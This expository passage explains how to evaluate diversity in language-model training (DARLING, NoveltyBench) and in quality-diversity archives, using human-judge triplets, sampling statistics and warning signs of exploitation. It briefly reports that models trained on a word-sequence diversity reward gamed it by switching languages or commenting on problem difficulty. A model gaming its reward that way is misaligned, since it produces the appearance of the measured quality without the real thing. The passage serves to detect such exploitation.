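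In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this kind of judge in a training reward. They trained a new classifier on the NoveltyBench labels, which matched people on 78% of the test pairs. Their method, DARLING, has the model write eight responses and multiplies each one's quality by the share of the other seven that the classifier labels as different. A response of quality 8 that differs from two of the others gets a reward of 8 × 2/7, or about 2.3, while one of quality 5 that differs from all seven gets 5. On mathematics problems, the multiplication also acts as a threshold, because a wrong answer has a quality of 0 and so gets no reward.

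The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred Llama's response to another model's. In the third row, the researchers replaced the classifier with a count of four-token sequences that appear in no other response.

| Training reward | Distinct responses out of 10 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| Quality only | 2.08 | 48.7% |
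| Quality × new word sequences | 3.59 | 53.8% |
| Quality × classifier (DARLING) | 5.49 | 55.2% |

The win rates in the last two rows are close, so checking quality alone would not have shown how much less variety the word-sequence reward produced. On mathematics problems, models trained with that reward often exploited it by switching languages or remarking on how hard the problem was.

DARLING's own score for distinct responses depends on the same human labels as the reward, so it is not an independent check. A mistake in those labels could raise both. In one published example, a user asks where to shop for a leather wallet and wants a single suggestion without the reasoning. The original model answered "Amazon" four times. After training, a larger model named three different stores in four responses, but it explained every choice at length. Two of the responses recommended Bellroy for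 different reasons. Li and colleagues call them meaningfully distinct, but a shopper might consider them the same suggestion.

The mathematics results are more convincing, because a program checks the answers, and they show a practical benefit from varied attempts. When a 4-billion-parameter model made 128 attempts at each problem, at least one was correct for 61.0% of problems with DARLING, compared with 53.4% with training on quality alone. Success on a single attempt also rose, from 23.4% to 26.9%.

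For open-ended prompts, the independent evidence is mixed. *Forty Shades of Blue* tests DARLING's training recipe on a different model. On NoveltyBench prompts, the average distance between responses, measured by a network that DARLING had not used, rose from 0.224 to 0.335. Another diversity measure fell slightly, from 0.493 to 0.480, and the quality score fell from 4.58 to 4.00. The main results of both papers rely on programs and models as judges, so they don't show whether people would notice or value the added variety.

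For an image archive, the best outside check is therefore a group of new human judges.

### Checking a finished archive

A user can test an archive with a few hundred questions. For each question, the program picks a random elite as the reference, one elite from a neighboring cell, and one from at least half the grid's width away. Judges who took no part in the search say which of the two is more like the reference. They should not know where the elites came from, and each question should use a different triplet.

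If 150 of 200 answers pick the elite from the near cell, agreement is 75%. The standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200), or about 3 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 69% to 81%. Guessing would give 50%, so the axes carry information about what people see. Whether 75% is a good result depends on how often people agree with each other.

To find out, the user can give 100 of the same questions to a second judge. If the two judges agree on 62.5% of them, no set of axes could be expected to match their answers more than 75% of the time, because 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. A 75% match would then be as good as possible. If the judges agree on 95% of the questions, perfect axes would match at least 95% of answers, and 75% would be a poor result. The 300 answers would take about 15 minutes for images and longer for clips of robots.

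An overall figure can also hide a problem in one part of the archive. Suppose half of the references come from the middle of the grid and half from its outer cells. Agreement on 85 out of 100 in the middle and 65 out of 100 in the outer cells gives the same total of 150. The 20-point difference is too large to be chance alone and suggests that the outer cells need new judgments.

These triplets won't catch smudges, which look unlike everything else, and they will rarely include both a near copy and its original, so someone also has to inspect individual cells. For each sampled elite, the program can use an independent similarity model to find the most similar elite anywhere in the archive. A person then looks at both and decides whether the sampled one is a valid solution, and whether seeing it adds anything once they have seen the other. The NoveltyBench labels are based on the second question.

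If 10% of the filled cells contain exploits, a random sample of 30 will include three on average and has about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of including none. Finding none in 30 is good evidence against a rate of 10%, but not against a rate of 2%, at which the sample would include no exploits 55% of the time. If the rate is 2%, it takes about 150 cells to have a 95% chance of finding at least one exploit. An image archive with 400 cells is small enough to inspect completely.

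If a robot's archive is meant for damage recovery, the user should not only look at the elites but also disable each leg in turn in the simulator and count how many elites still walk.

People may not want the alternatives even if they see them as diverse. In the Mechanical Turk study, participants picked QDHF's images as more diverse more often than they picked them as the ones they preferred. Zhang and colleagues leave open how much diversity users want, and note that someone asking for the best car to buy may be better served by a consistent answer.

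To measure demand, the user can ask people to choose elites for a stated purpose and count how many cells they pick from. People should also be able to answer that they would use none of the elites. If 50 people with different purposes choose pictures from 30 cells, the variety is useful to them. If 45 of them choose from the same three cells, most of the archive adds little for those purposes, even if everyone agrees that its pictures look different.

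### Warning signs during a run

The clearest warning of exploitation is that coverage rises while agreement with new judges falls. For example, coverage might grow from 60% to 76% while agreement drops from 80% to 68%, with 200 new answers at each check. The 12-point drop has a margin of error of about 9 points, so it is probably real. The two agreement percentages are comparable only if both checks use the same axes and the same distances between near and far cells. Saving the archive at regular intervals lets the user return to the last version that people agreed with.

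New elites may also gather at the edges of the grid. In a 20-by-20 archive, the outermost ring has 76 of the 400 cells, or 19%. If 60 of the last 100 newly filled cells are in that ring, the search may be pushing the descriptor to extremes that no real solution reaches. But a search also often fills the middle first, and bounds that are too narrow can force good solutions into the outer cells. Looking at the pictures will usually show the cause.

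When a model such as DreamSim answers the similarity questions, people should answer a sample of them too. If the model and people agree on 80 of 100 questions early in the run but only 60 of 100 later, the model has become a poor substitute for people on the solutions the search now produces. More answers from the model would then only fit the axes more closely to its mistakes, so people should answer the remaining questions. The quality score should also be compared with human ratings, because in QDAIF it stopped tracking them among the highest-scoring texts.
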